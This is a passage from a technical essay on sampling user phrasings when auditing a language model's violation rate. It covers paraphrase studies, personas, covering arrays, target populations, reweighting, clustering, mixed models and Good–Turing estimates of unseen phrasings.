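The realism check is a particular problem for unusual strata. It lowered the filter's performance on African American English more than either of the other checks did, perhaps because the model that measured perplexity was biased against the dialect's features. It would probably also reject "ibuprofin w bp pils ok", since misspelled fragments are much less predictable than full sentences. Auditors who want such phrasings should judge their realism by comparing them with real messages of the same kind.

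Two generators can also produce quite different text for the same stratum. When rewriting sentences into African American English, GPT-4o changed about 5% of a sentence on average and DeepSeek changed 22%. If a study finds that dialect has a weak effect, the reason might just be that the generator added very little dialect.

### What the audit of nine models found

Chataigner and colleagues then used the paraphrases to test nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The questions came from BBQ, a test for social bias, and from eight subjects in MMLU, a set of exam questions. For comparison, the two generators also wrote paraphrases without instructions about type.

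The two kinds of paraphrase had similar effects on average, and neither changed any model's accuracy by more than 1.8% on BBQ or 3.8% on MMLU. All percentage changes here are relative, so a fall from 50% to 44% counts as 12%. Individual types of paraphrase sometimes had much larger effects. Gemma3-12B's accuracy on abstract algebra fell by nearly 12% when the grammatical voice changed, while its accuracy on econometrics rose by 5.56% when synonyms replaced some words.

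The algebra result could easily be chance. MMLU has only 100 test questions on abstract algebra. Gemma3-12B answered 57% of all the MMLU questions in the study correctly, and at that rate a 12% fall would be about seven questions. Suppose rewording changes whether 20 of the 100 answers are right, and each is equally likely to change for better or worse. The model would then lose six or more correct answers about 13% of the time, even if voice change had no overall effect. (Two rewordings of each question went into the published figure, which reduces the noise somewhat.)

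This was also one of 40 combinations of eight subjects and five types for Gemma3-12B alone. If all 40 behaved like the example, the largest fall by chance would typically be about ten questions. Many of the sentences may not have been proper voice changes, because the filter's precision was 43%.

The study's significance tests cover whole datasets, not single subjects. On MMLU, 2 of the 45 combinations of model and type had a p-value below 0.05, about what chance would produce. Chataigner and colleagues point out that a model can change many answers without a significant result if the changes go in both directions. But an auditor checking whether a stratum has a higher violation rate needs evidence that the changes consistently go in one direction.

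BBQ, which has far more questions, provides stronger evidence. Of the 45 combinations, 16 were significant, when chance would give about two, and all five types affected Gemma3-12B. Uncontrolled paraphrases also had a significant effect on eight of the nine models, so an auditor can discover that wording matters without separate types, but the types help to show which wording matters. The p-values need some caution because a change from 29.61% to 29.60% counted as significant.

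Using separate types also covers wordings that uncontrolled paraphrasing mostly misses. When the researchers ran their filters on the uncontrolled paraphrases, most counted as formal style or synonym replacement, and very few as preposition changes. The filters let through many false positives, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

### Learners and personas

Language proficiency is harder to imitate with rules because learners differ in both level and first language. Lee and colleagues combined two levels, basic and intermediate, with ten first languages. They replaced difficult words, removed grammar above the chosen level and added errors especially common in essays by speakers of each first language. Models' accuracy fell by up to 46.3% on learner English, compared with 12.5% on dialects.

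Part of that fall may come from damaged questions. In one maths problem, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert". A patient reader could work out the comparison, but a model that gets it wrong may do so because information is missing, not because of the learner's style. Messages written by real learners would avoid this problem, but they cost more to collect.

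An auditor can also describe a person and have a model generate phrasings for that person. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite 129 search queries as six invented people might phrase them, including Emily the scientist and Noah, a curious child. It did the same for eight groups defined by a single trait, such as voice-search users or non-native speakers. A query about what to do if antibiotics cause nausea became, in Noah's version, a question about how to feel better "if medicine for sickness makes me throw up".

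Pairs of annotators checked a tenth of the queries. For each query, they saw the intended persona beside another and chose which was more likely to have written it. They could also answer "equally likely", which counted as correct, so both annotators would have been right 44% of the time by guessing. They were both right for 87% of Emily's queries but 55% of those by another persona, Priya. They judged that at least 92% of each persona's queries kept the original meaning, compared with 67% of the queries for the general "child" group.

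Personas can introduce stereotypes and change what the person is asking. One persona, Anne, is a retired nurse who prefers voice search, so a query about a business book became a request for an "audio explanation" of it. Another, Ahmed, is a journalist, so a question about how much money to take to Bangkok became one about a reporter's travel budget. Similarly, a persona of an elderly patient might produce messages about ibuprofen that mention grandchildren but don't reflect how older people word their requests.

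The annotators couldn't reliably catch stereotypes, because they may have shared them. All were native English speakers, yet they had to judge whether a query looked as if a non-native speaker had written it. Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether people agree with the profiles, not whether real users write that way.

The results can also be circular. The "child" group got the worst search results of any user profile, most likely because its description told GPT-4 to misspell words. An auditor could still use personas to think of wordings to test, but should compare those wordings with real messages from the group before reporting a violation rate for "children" or "non-native speakers".

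### Combining dimensions

The number of strata grows quickly when an auditor combines dimensions. Four dimensions with three levels each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and eight would give 6,561. If the auditor spread 400 phrasings over 81 combinations, each would get about five, too few to estimate its violation rate.

Software testers often reduce the number with a covering array, a list of combinations in which every pair of levels occurs together at least once. Nine rows are enough for four dimensions with three levels:

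| Row | Tone | Dialect | Spelling | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | Standard American | Clean | Fragment |
| 2 | Neutral | African American | One typo | One sentence |
| 3 | Neutral | Indian | Many typos | With backstory |
| 4 | Polite | Standard American | One typo | With backstory |
| 5 | Polite | African American | Many typos | Fragment |
| 6 | Polite | Indian | Clean | One sentence |
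| 7 | Anxious | Standard American | Many typos | One sentence |
| 8 | Anxious | African American | Clean | With backstory |
| 9 | Anxious | Indian | One typo | Fragment |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs of levels appears exactly once. Numbering the levels of each dimension 0, 1 and 2 and listing all nine pairs of tone (a) and dialect (b) gives the first two columns. Spelling is the remainder when a + b is divided by 3, and length is the remainder when 2a + b is divided by 3. No shorter array is possible, because tone and dialect alone have nine pairs.

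With 400 phrasings, each row gets about 44, and each level of a dimension gets about 133 across its three rows. That is enough to notice if, for example, anxious messages fail much more often than neutral ones. If only row 7 fails, the auditor can't tell whether the cause is the tone, the typos or some combination. New phrasings that change one feature of row 7 at a time would help separate these possible causes.

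Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three features at once. The nine rows contain only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three levels. An anxious message in African American English with many typos never appears, so a failure limited to such messages would go unnoticed however many phrasings the auditor wrote for each row. Covering all 108 combinations would take 27 rows. Testers often cover only pairs because they expect most faults to depend on one or two settings, but for language models that is only an assumption.

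Some combinations can't exist in practice. Rows 5 and 9 combine fragments with a dialect, but a fragment like "ibuprofin w bp pils ok" has too little grammar to show a dialect. Deleting those rows would also leave other pairs uncovered, since row 5 is the only polite message with many typos. If the auditor counts all fragments as Standard American, the smallest array that covers every remaining pair has 11 rows: three fragments, two longer messages in Standard American English and three in each of the other dialects. A spoken request also can't contain typing errors, although transcription software may get a drug's name wrong.

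Other combinations are possible but rare, such as a long, formal letter about painkillers from a beginner in English. An auditor looking for failures should keep them in the array, because somebody may send such a message and would still need the warning.

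## Can a sample of phrasings be unbiased, and relative to which population?

A covering array gives every row the same number of phrasings, although anxious fragments in Indian English are surely much rarer than plain full sentences. If the auditor averaged the results of all nine rows, the average would describe a population in which every row is equally common, which isn't true of any hospital's patients. Whether the sample is biased depends on which population the auditor wants the average to describe.

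Statisticians call an estimate biased if, over many repetitions of the sampling, its average differs from the true value. For the violation rate,

bias = average estimate − V, where V = Σ w(x) · v(x)

The definition of V includes the weights w(x), which depend on the target population. Until the auditor chooses that population, V has no value and the sample is neither biased nor unbiased. The same 400 phrasings can be unbiased for one population and badly skewed for another.

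### Why "all possible phrasings" is not a population

An auditor can't avoid choosing a population by giving every possible phrasing the same weight, because an infinite set of strings has no uniform distribution. The set is infinite because there is no limit to how long a message can be. If each phrasing had the same probability p above zero, the probabilities of enough of them would add up to more than 1, and if p were zero, the total would be zero instead of 1.

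A limit on length makes the set of strings finite, but equal weights still aren't sensible. With 26 letters and a space, each extra character multiplies the number of strings by 27. Of all strings with up to 100 characters, about 96% have exactly 100, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Even among meaningful messages, long ones vastly outnumber short ones because there are so many possible backstories to include, so a uniform sample would contain practically no fragments.

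An auditor can also sample evenly from a list written by hand, but then the share of each kind of phrasing depends on what the author put in the list. If the list has ten names for ibuprofen and three are misspelled, 30% of the phrasings will contain a misspelling. If the author adds ten more misspellings, the share rises to 65%, even though users misspell the drug no more often than before.

Noam Chomsky raised a similar objection to corpora, the collections of texts that linguists use as evidence. As Lancaster University's *Sampling and Representativeness* summarises it, language is infinite, so any corpus must be skewed. Váradi answers in *Corpus Linguistics* that theorists study possible sentences whereas corpus linguists study actual ones, and a community can produce only a finite number of those. The same answer works for an audit, because a hospital's patients send a finite number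 of messages in a year. Each message has a frequency, though the frequencies are hard to find out.

### Three populations for one request

Suppose 60% of the messages that make the ibuprofen request are full sentences, 30% are fragments and 10% are in a dialect. The model omits the warning from 2% of its replies to full sentences, 5% of its replies to fragments and 12% of its replies to dialect messages. The violation rate then depends on whose messages the auditor wants to describe:

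| Target population | Full sentences | Fragments | Dialect | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current traffic | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.9% |
| Three groups weighted equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.3% |
| Expected traffic after a new clinic opens | 40% | 30% | 30% | 5.9% |

All three figures are correct, and the model behaves identically in every row.

Current traffic is the natural choice for a hospital that wants to know how many warnings its patients are missing now. The auditor still has to decide whether to count messages or people. If dialect speakers send 10% of the messages, but half as many each as everyone else, they make up about 18% of the users. Current traffic also reflects the current product. Patients who got poor answers may have stopped asking, which would make the results look better than if everyone had stayed.

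Equal weights express a judgement that a failure rate in one group matters as much as the same rate in another, however few people belong to it. They don't describe any real patient population, and the result depends on how the auditor divides the groups. Splitting the full sentences into polite and neutral ones, each with a 2% failure rate, would lower the equally weighted figure from 6.3% to 5.25%. Publishing the rate for each group avoids this arbitrariness and lets readers apply their own weights.

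Software engineers can describe future use with an operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes this as a quantitative account of how people will use a system, which developers can use to decide where to spend their effort. Slides by Musa (1999) give part of a profile for a telephone system, in which an answered voice call to a customer without a pager has a probability of 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17 and a fax 0.15. Testers who follow such a profile spend the most time on the operations that customers use most, so ending testing early does the least damage.

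Williams's (2014) tutorial in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* distributes test cases according to both the operational profile (how often each operation is used) and how critical each operation is. An auditor could similarly give extra weight to messages that mention weak kidneys, because a missing warning would do those users more harm. The weighted average would then measure expected harm, so the auditor shouldn't report it as the share of users who miss a warning.

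Musa's method is harder to apply to phrasings than to telephone calls because nobody has a list of the ways users will word a question, whereas engineers have one of the operations they built. The auditor can only forecast the shares of broad strata, perhaps using data from a similar hospital that already runs the service, and correct the forecast once messages arrive.

### What linguists mean by a representative corpus

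Corpus linguists have the same problem on a larger scale, because they want a collection of texts to represent a whole language. Their usual starting point is Biber's *Representativeness in Corpus Design* (1993), whose first section appears in *Corpus representativeness and balance*, a teaching unit hosted by Lancaster University. Biber complains that researchers worry mostly about the size of a corpus, when they should first define the target population and the sampling method. Unless they settle which texts belong to the population and what categories it contains, nobody can judge how well the sample represents it.

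They also need a sampling frame, an itemised list of the population's members from which to draw. The LOB corpus covers British English printed in 1961, and its compilers took their books from a national bibliography and their newspapers and magazines from a press guide. Its American counterpart, the Brown corpus, was sampled from the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island. That frame represented everything in print less well, but it had clear boundaries. No such list exists for speech, and Biber notes that people constantly produce more speech in everyday conversation.

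Biber calls a sample representative to the extent that it "includes the full range of variability in a population". He therefore rejects proportional samples, in which each category is as common as it is in the population. If 90% of the texts in a language are conversations, he argues, a proportional corpus would mostly repeat the same kind of text, while linguists are more interested in the other 10%. He adds that books and news broadcasts have influence out of proportion to their number.

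Váradi objects that nobody can measure this kind of importance, so the compilers' opinions would shape a corpus that is supposed to provide hard evidence. He also thinks that "representative" has a clear meaning to statisticians and the public, and that linguists shouldn't redefine the word just because their corpora can't meet that definition. But he agrees with Biber that proportional sampling of text types is probably impossible. Humour makes up 9 of the 500 texts in the Brown corpus, or 1.8%, but no one could establish what share of American writing in 1961 was humorous without already having the sample that researchers are trying to design.

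His solution is to represent a population only in features that researchers know from an independent source. Census figures, for example, give the age and sex of a country's speakers. For part of the British National Corpus, researchers chose 124 adults by sex, age and social class and had them record their conversations for up to a week. A hospital could similarly recruit patients according to its records and ask to see the messages they would write anyway. Such a panel would miss rare kinds of message unless it was very large. The compilers of the British corpus worried that they would miss lectures and legal proceedings in the same way, so they collected those separately.

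Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022), in *Approaches to Representativeness in Previous Corpus Linguistic Research*, list ten meanings of "representative" and find little consensus on the term in either linguistics or statistics. Two of these meanings matter most for an audit. A sample that is a "miniature of the population" suits estimating the average violation rate, while one that covers the population's variety suits searching for the worst-served group. If an auditor writes only that the phrasings are representative, readers can't tell which meaning applies.

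Váradi asks for more than an auditor needs, though. A sample with the wrong proportions can still give an unbiased average if the auditor knows the right proportions and reweights the sample to match them. An auditor can therefore use Biber's approach and still get a proportional estimate. The circularity that worries Váradi remains, because the auditor must know the population's proportions before reweighting.

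### Where real phrasings come from

WildChat, with a million conversations, is the obvious public source. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models through a public website in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. That offer attracted developers and probably discouraged people with private medical worries. WildChat also contains few examples of any particular request. If one conversation in 50,000 were about painkillers and blood pressure, there would be about 20 in total.

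Researchers then narrow the population further. Mehri and colleagues took their coding and writing conversations from an English-only version of WildChat with duplicates removed. That is reasonable for testing simulators, but removing duplicates would be a mistake when estimating a violation rate, because it reduces the weight of short phrasings the most. If 50 people type the same short question, it appears only once in the cleaned data, while 50 long messages with different backstories all remain.

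Crowdsourcing can collect many wordings of the same need. The UQV100 collection has about 108 search queries for each backstory, far more wordings of one need than a public log is likely to contain. But its population is people who do paid tasks online, and they wrote their queries after reading somebody else's description of the need. They could borrow words from the description, and they weren't searching to meet a need of their own. Crowdsourced wordings are probably better for finding out what kinds of phrasing exist than for estimating how common each kind is.

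Developers' private logs come closest to a complete sampling frame for current traffic, but outsiders rarely see them. Chataigner and colleagues say auditors lack large, high-quality data on users because of privacy, and they take their types of paraphrase from the linguistic literature instead. But auditors can't learn from that literature what share of a particular product's users write in each of those ways. Chataigner and colleagues also advise auditors to define the target users before generating anything.

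An outside auditor could correct a skewed sample without seeing a developer's messages, as long as it knew what share of them fell in each stratum. The developer could run the auditor's classifier on its logs and release only the counts. The classifier would need to be accurate, especially for small strata. For example, if 2% of messages are in a dialect, and the classifier recognises 70% of those but wrongly labels 5% of the others as dialect, the developer would report 6.3%. The auditor could measure these error rates on a sample of messages labelled by speakers of the dialect, then correct the count.

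Other records often describe the wrong features. Atkins, Clear and Ostler, in a 1992 paper, distinguish external criteria, such as who wrote a text and for whom, from internal ones, such as how formal its language is. Most of the strata in an audit of phrasings are internal, but a hospital's records cover external features, such as patients' ages and perhaps their first languages. Matching the sample to the hospital's age distribution will correct the share of fragments only if, within each age group, fragments are as common in the sample as in the patients' own messages.

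The auditor should report the source of the phrasings and how they were selected. *Recent trends in corpus design and reporting* found that even studies with newly built corpora often leave out the sampling method or the number of texts. Without those details, a reader can't tell which population a violation rate describes.

### The bias of a skewed sample

Once the auditor has chosen a population, the bias is easy to calculate. Let W_h be the share of stratum h in the population, s_h its share in the test suite and v_h its violation rate. The true rate is the sum of W_h · v_h, while the suite gives the sum of s_h · v_h on average. Subtracting one from the other gives

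bias = Σ (s_h − W_h) · v_h, summed over the strata

In the hospital's current traffic, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10% and the rates are 2%, 5% and 12%, so the true violation rate is 1.2 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 3.9%. Suppose a language model writes the test suite and produces 97% full sentences, 3% fragments and no dialect. The suite will report about 1.94 + 0.15 = 2.1%. The formula gives the same difference from each stratum's error:

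0.37 × 2 − 0.27 × 5 − 0.10 × 12 = −1.8 percentage points

The differences between shares always add up to zero, so the bias is zero if every stratum has the same violation rate, however skewed the suite is. The bias is largest when the generator underproduces the phrasings that the model handles worst, so an auditor can't assume that small errors in the shares are harmless. Here the missing dialect messages are only a tenth of the traffic, but replacing them with full sentences causes most of the error.

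Adding more phrasings from the same generator doesn't correct the error, and it makes the auditor much more confident in the wrong rate. With 400 phrasings, the reported rate of 2.1% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the true rate of 3.9% lies somewhat outside the usual 95% interval. With 40,000 phrasings, the interval runs from about 1.9% to 2.2%.

The formula also assumes that the suite's fragments fail as often as users' fragments do. If the generator writes tidier fragments that fail 3% of the time instead of 5%, a suite with the right shares would still give an overall failure rate of 3.3% instead of 3.9%. Models tend to write more tidily than people, so correcting the shares removes only part of the bias.

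### Correcting the weights afterwards

The simplest correction is post-stratification. The auditor calculates the violation rate in each stratum of the sample and combines the rates using the population's shares instead of the sample's. This is equivalent to weighting each phrasing by W_h / s_h. In the example, each full sentence would count as 0.62 phrasings and each fragment as 10.

Importance weighting applies the same idea to individual phrasings. If q(x) is the probability that the generator produces phrasing x, the weighted estimate from n phrasings is

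V̂ = (1/n) · Σ [w(x) / q(x)] · y(x)

where y(x) is 1 if the reply breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. A phrasing that users write ten times as often as the generator does counts ten times. The estimate is unbiased as long as the generator has some chance of producing every phrasing that users write.

Nobody knows w(x) for a single string, but an auditor who has a sample of real messages can estimate it by training a classifier to tell them from generated ones and converting its probabilities into weights. With equal numbers of both, a message that the classifier gives a 99% probability of being real gets a weight of 0.99/0.01 = 99, and one that it gives a 1% probability gets about 0.01. The better the classifier separates the two kinds, the more the result depends on a few generated messages that happen to look real. Simulated users were easy to tell from real ones in the comparison by Mehri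 and colleagues, so the weights on their messages could be very uneven.

Large weights make an estimate unstable. Only about 12 of the 400 phrasings in the skewed suite are fragments, but they are weighted to represent 30% of users. At a violation rate of 5%, there is a 54% chance that none of the 12 fails, which makes the estimate too low. Occasionally two or three fail, which makes it far too high. For the two strata that the suite contains, the weighted total has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The auditor could get the same precision from 63 phrasings, with 42 full sentences and 21 fragments. Capping the weights would make the estimate steadier but bring back some of the bias.

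Weighting cannot correct for dialect, because the suite contains no dialect messages and the weight W_h / s_h would divide by zero. Statisticians call this a lack of support. Suppose the auditor knows the other two rates exactly. They contribute 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7 points, and dialect contributes a tenth of its rate, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The total therefore lies between 2.7% and 12.7%, and more testing of the other two strata cannot narrow that range.

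Some calculations hide the gap. If the auditor drops the empty stratum and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, the answer is 3.0%. That figure is right only if dialect speakers miss the warning as often as everyone else does on average, which is what the auditor should be checking. The auditor can instead narrow the range by stating an assumption openly. For example, if the auditor assumes that the dialect rate is between 5% and 20%, the total is between 3.2% and 4.7%.

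Collecting some dialect messages is a better solution, and 30 from real speakers would improve the estimate more than any number of extra full sentences. The dialect rate would then have a standard error of about 6 points. Because dialect is only a tenth of the traffic, this would add only 0.6 points of uncertainty to the total.

### How many phrasings each stratum needs

An auditor who can choose the sample in advance has several ways to divide it. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has in the population. Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise average for a fixed number of tests. It makes the size n_h of each stratum's sample proportional to

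W_h · √(v_h · (1 − v_h))

The square root is the standard deviation of a yes/no outcome with rate v_h. A stratum gets more phrasings if it is more common or if its failure rate is closer to 50%. The table below compares the options for 400 phrasings, using the hospital's figures. The last two columns are standard errors in percentage points.

| Allocation | Full sentences | Fragments | Dialect | Error of the average | Error for dialect |
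|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 240 | 120 | 40 | 0.96 | 5.1 |
| Neyman | 185 | 144 | 71 | 0.91 | 3.9 |
| Equal | 133 | 133 | 134 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

Equal allocation estimates the average as precisely as proportional allocation here and cuts the error for dialect speakers almost in half. The auditor must still weight the three groups' results by 60, 30 and 10% to calculate the average. Equal allocation doesn't reduce precision here partly because of how users are divided among the groups; if 95% of users wrote full sentences, it would make the average noticeably less precise.

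Stratification itself barely improves the precision of the average in this example. A simple random sample of 400 messages would have a standard error of 0.97 points. Differences between strata account for only 2.4% of the variance, and the rest comes from differences between messages within a stratum. Biber argues that stratified samples represent a population better because categories of text typically differ more from each other than texts within a category do. That may be true of grammar, but it isn't true of yes/no outcomes at these rates. Strata mainly help an auditor by guaranteeing enough messages from each group and making it possible to weight them.

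Neyman allocation also requires the violation rates before the test has measured them. Auditors can estimate them from a pilot, but estimates from small pilots are unreliable. If full sentences have a true violation rate of 2%, a pilot of 20 has a 67% chance of showing no violations. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the formula would assign that stratum no further phrasings. Setting a minimum for every stratum avoids this.

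### Paraphrases that fail together

All these standard errors are calculated as if each phrasing gave independent information. Auditors often test many requests and write several paraphrases of each. A typical suite might have 50 requests about different drug interactions and 20 paraphrases of each, for a total of 1,000 phrasings. If the model lacks information about one of the interactions, it will probably omit the warning from most of those 20 replies, so the last few will add little to the first few.

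The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between requests. At 0, two paraphrases of the same request are no more alike in their results than two unrelated phrasings. At 1, all paraphrases of a request pass or fail together. With m paraphrases of each request and n phrasings in total, the number of independent tests that would give the same precision is

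n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 phrasings carry as much information as about 95 independent tests (1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5)). At a violation rate of 10%, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points. An auditor who treated the phrasings as independent would report 0.9 percentage points.

Writing more paraphrases of the same requests soon stops helping. With the same correlation, 50 requests can never give more than the equivalent of 100 independent tests, however many paraphrases each has, and five paraphrases per request already give 83. Spreading 1,000 phrasings over 500 requests, with two paraphrases each, would give 667. New requests are therefore much more useful than new wordings for estimating an average over many requests, unless wording has such a strong effect that ρ is close to zero.

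The calculation treats the 50 requests as a sample from a larger population of requests. If the rule covers exactly 50 drug interactions and the suite includes them all, the standard error comes only from variation within requests and is about 0.7 points. The correct figure depends on the target population.

Clusters also occur within one request when a generator keeps reusing the same sentence patterns. Collecting 50 replies to the same phrasing creates another kind of cluster. Those replies measure v(x) very precisely for that phrasing but provide little information about how the model would reply to a different one.

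### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists learned about this problem from Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In a typical experiment of the time, researchers compared participants' reaction times when reading two kinds of word. They treated the participants as a sample of people in general (a random effect) but analysed the words as if they were the only ones that existed (a fixed effect). A significant result then showed that other people would probably react the same way to those particular words. Researchers usually claimed that other words of the same kinds would also have the same effect, which the result didn't show.

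Auditors can make the same mistake with phrasings. Suppose an auditor collects 50 replies to each of 20 dialect messages and 20 standard ones, and the model fails more often on the dialect messages. With 2,000 replies, even a small difference will look significant. But another 20 dialect messages might give the opposite result, because the effective sample size is closer to 20 messages per group than to 1,000 replies.

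Clark built on earlier work by Coleman, as Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, recount. His solution combined two standard tests, F₁, which compares the conditions across participants, and F₂, which compares them across items such as words. The combined statistic is

min F′ = (F₁ · F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

In an experiment with two conditions and a few dozen participants and items, F must exceed roughly 4 to be significant. If F₁ and F₂ are both 6, each test is significant on its own, but min F′ is 3, which is not significant.

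Forster and Dickinson soon confirmed through simulations, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, that the problem could be serious. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that Clark's solution, min F′, is very conservative when items differ little or when participants respond similarly to the treatment, so it can miss real effects.

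Other psychologists questioned whether the correction was always necessary. *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen, 1999) was an influential reply. Clark's argument assumes that researchers pick the items for each condition randomly and independently, but they often match the items instead, as Schuurman (2011) explains in a summary of the debate. If the words in both conditions are equally long and common, differences between words distort the comparison less. Schuurman concludes that F₁ is enough when researchers have carefully matched or counterbalanced the items, and recommends min F′ when they can't.

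An auditor can match phrasings closely by writing every request both as a full sentence and as a fragment. A hard request then raises the violation rate in both groups, so its difficulty cancels out of the difference. This makes the comparison fair for the chosen requests, but it doesn't show how far the result applies to others. For example, fragments might cause failures for questions about ibuprofen but not for questions about antihistamines. An auditor who tested mostly painkillers would then find a larger average effect than one who tested mostly antihistamines.

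### Mixed models

Mixed models have largely replaced Clark's test because they can estimate several kinds of variation at once. Baayen and colleagues explain them with invented data from three participants who each respond to three words. Each word appears a short or long interval after another word. In the long condition, the average reaction time is 522.2 milliseconds. The first participant is 26.2 milliseconds faster than average, and responses to the first word are 28.3 milliseconds faster. Subtracting both, and another 2.0 for random noise, gives this participant's observed time of 466 milliseconds for that word. Responses are 19 milliseconds faster on average with the short interval, but only 8 milliseconds faster for this participant.

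Participants and words are crossed in this design, since every participant sees every word. In an audit, requests and strata are usually crossed too, because the auditor can write each request in each stratum. Individual paraphrases are nested, because each belongs to only one request. For a yes/no outcome, a model that compares fragments with full sentences could be

log [v / (1 − v)] = β₀ + β₁ · f + a_r + b_r · f + c_x

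Here v is the probability of a violation, f is 1 for a fragment and 0 for a full sentence, and β₁ is the typical effect of writing a fragment. The term a_r lets request r be easier or harder than average, b_r lets fragments matter more for some requests than for others, and c_x is any remaining effect specific to phrasing x. The model treats a_r, b_r and c_x as random draws and estimates how widely each varies.

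Leaving out b_r assumes that fragments have the same effect on every request, which can produce far too many false positives if they don't. Estimating c_x requires several replies to at least some of the phrasings, since you can't tell from a single reply whether the wording or chance caused a failure. The model also needs a reasonable number of requests. With only three participants in their example, Baayen and colleagues got an estimated correlation of exactly −1 between two of the random effects, a sign that the model was too complex for the data.

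A mixed model generalises from the tested phrasings to others from the same source. If a language model wrote all the fragments, β₁ describes the effect of that language model's fragments, and a narrow interval around β₁ is not evidence about the fragments patients type. The auditor could include some real messages in every stratum and add the source of each phrasing to the mixed model as another variable. The difference between the two sources would then show how well the generated fragments approximate real ones.

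## How can the share of phrasings not yet seen be estimated?

Any sample an auditor takes will miss some of the kinds of message that users send. Statisticians can estimate how often users will send these missing kinds without knowing what they are. The missing mass is the probability that a message drawn at random from the population is of a kind not in the sample, and the sample coverage is one minus the missing mass.

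I. J. Good published the method in 1953, drawing on his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025). Turing had a simple argument for the formula, but according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Good later forgot the details. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Efron and Thisted applied it to Shakespeare's vocabulary, treating his known works as a sample, and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026).

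### Counting the kinds seen once

Suppose an auditor draws 200 messages at random and sorts them into kinds, and 30 kinds occur exactly once. Now set one message aside and check whether its kind occurs among the other 199. It will be missing only if it is one of those 30. The messages came in random order, so any of them could have been the last. The chance that the last draw brought something new was therefore about 30/200, or 15%, and the chance for the next draw is nearly the same. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

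missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the sample size. The sample coverage here is about 85%.

*Forking* (2026) gives the exact relation behind the estimate. If kind i has probability pᵢ, then

average of f₁ / n = Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1)

The term (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1) is the chance that n − 1 draws all miss kind i, so the sum is the average missing mass after n − 1 draws. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average for a sample of n, but with 200 messages the difference is tiny.

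Sampling error matters more. If 15 kinds occur exactly twice (f₂ = 15), a common approximation gives a standard error of √(f₁ · (1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n, or 3.7 percentage points, so the missing mass could plausibly be from 8% to 22%. Guarantees that hold for any population are much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes one that allows an error of about 36 points for 200 draws at 95% confidence.

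Auditors can also estimate how many kinds they have missed with the Chao1 estimator, f₁² / (2f₂), which gives 30 in this example. If the sample contains 60 kinds, those are about two thirds of all kinds, but they account for 85% of messages because the missing kinds are rare. The Chao1 estimate tends to be too low, since a sample contains little information about extremely rare kinds.

### Software testing as species discovery

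*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these estimates into software testing. It studies fuzzers, which test programs by feeding them huge numbers of partly random inputs. It treats each input as an animal caught in a survey, whose species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as the path the input takes through the code. The fuzzer produces species i with a fixed probability pᵢ, but the estimates don't require knowing these probabilities or the number of species.

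Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below 1 in a million, and by the Chao1 estimate, AFL had found 98% of the paths it could reach. Estimates based on the time since the last discovery were much less reliable, sometimes changing by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. An auditor who stops because the last few phrasings were all familiar is relying on a similarly erratic measure.

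Böhme also uses the missing mass to put an upper limit on the risk of undiscovered errors. Inputs that cause an error are counted as species of their own. If no input has caused an error, every such species is still undiscovered, so their combined probability can't exceed the missing mass. If the model gave the warning in all 200 replies, the violation rate would be at most about 15% by this argument. That figure is an estimate, and allowing for sampling error raises it to about 22%.

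The argument holds only if errors can be recognised reliably and probabilities stay the same during testing. Böhme also assumes that the same input always gives the same result. Language models can give different replies to the same phrasing, but an auditor can treat a phrasing and its reply together as one draw.

A simpler calculation gives a much tighter limit. If the violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

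p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 200 draws contain no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 1.5%, a tenth of the limit from Böhme's argument. The auditor also doesn't have to define any kinds. For the overall violation rate in the sampled population, the rule of three is the better choice whenever more than three kinds occur exactly once.

But a low overall rate can hide a complete failure in a small group. If 1% of users write in a dialect and the model never warns them, there is a 13% chance that 200 draws contain none of their messages. The missing mass helps here because it estimates the share of users who write in ways the audit hasn't covered, regardless of how the model responds to them.

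It can also help an auditor decide whether to continue. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a company whose fuzzer could be part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme set no limit on the remaining risk, so the decision to stop depended mostly on the tester's experience. He instead suggests extrapolating the missing mass to m further tests:

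missing mass after n + m tests ≈ (f₁ / n) · [n · f₀ / (n · f₀ + f₁)]^(m + 1)

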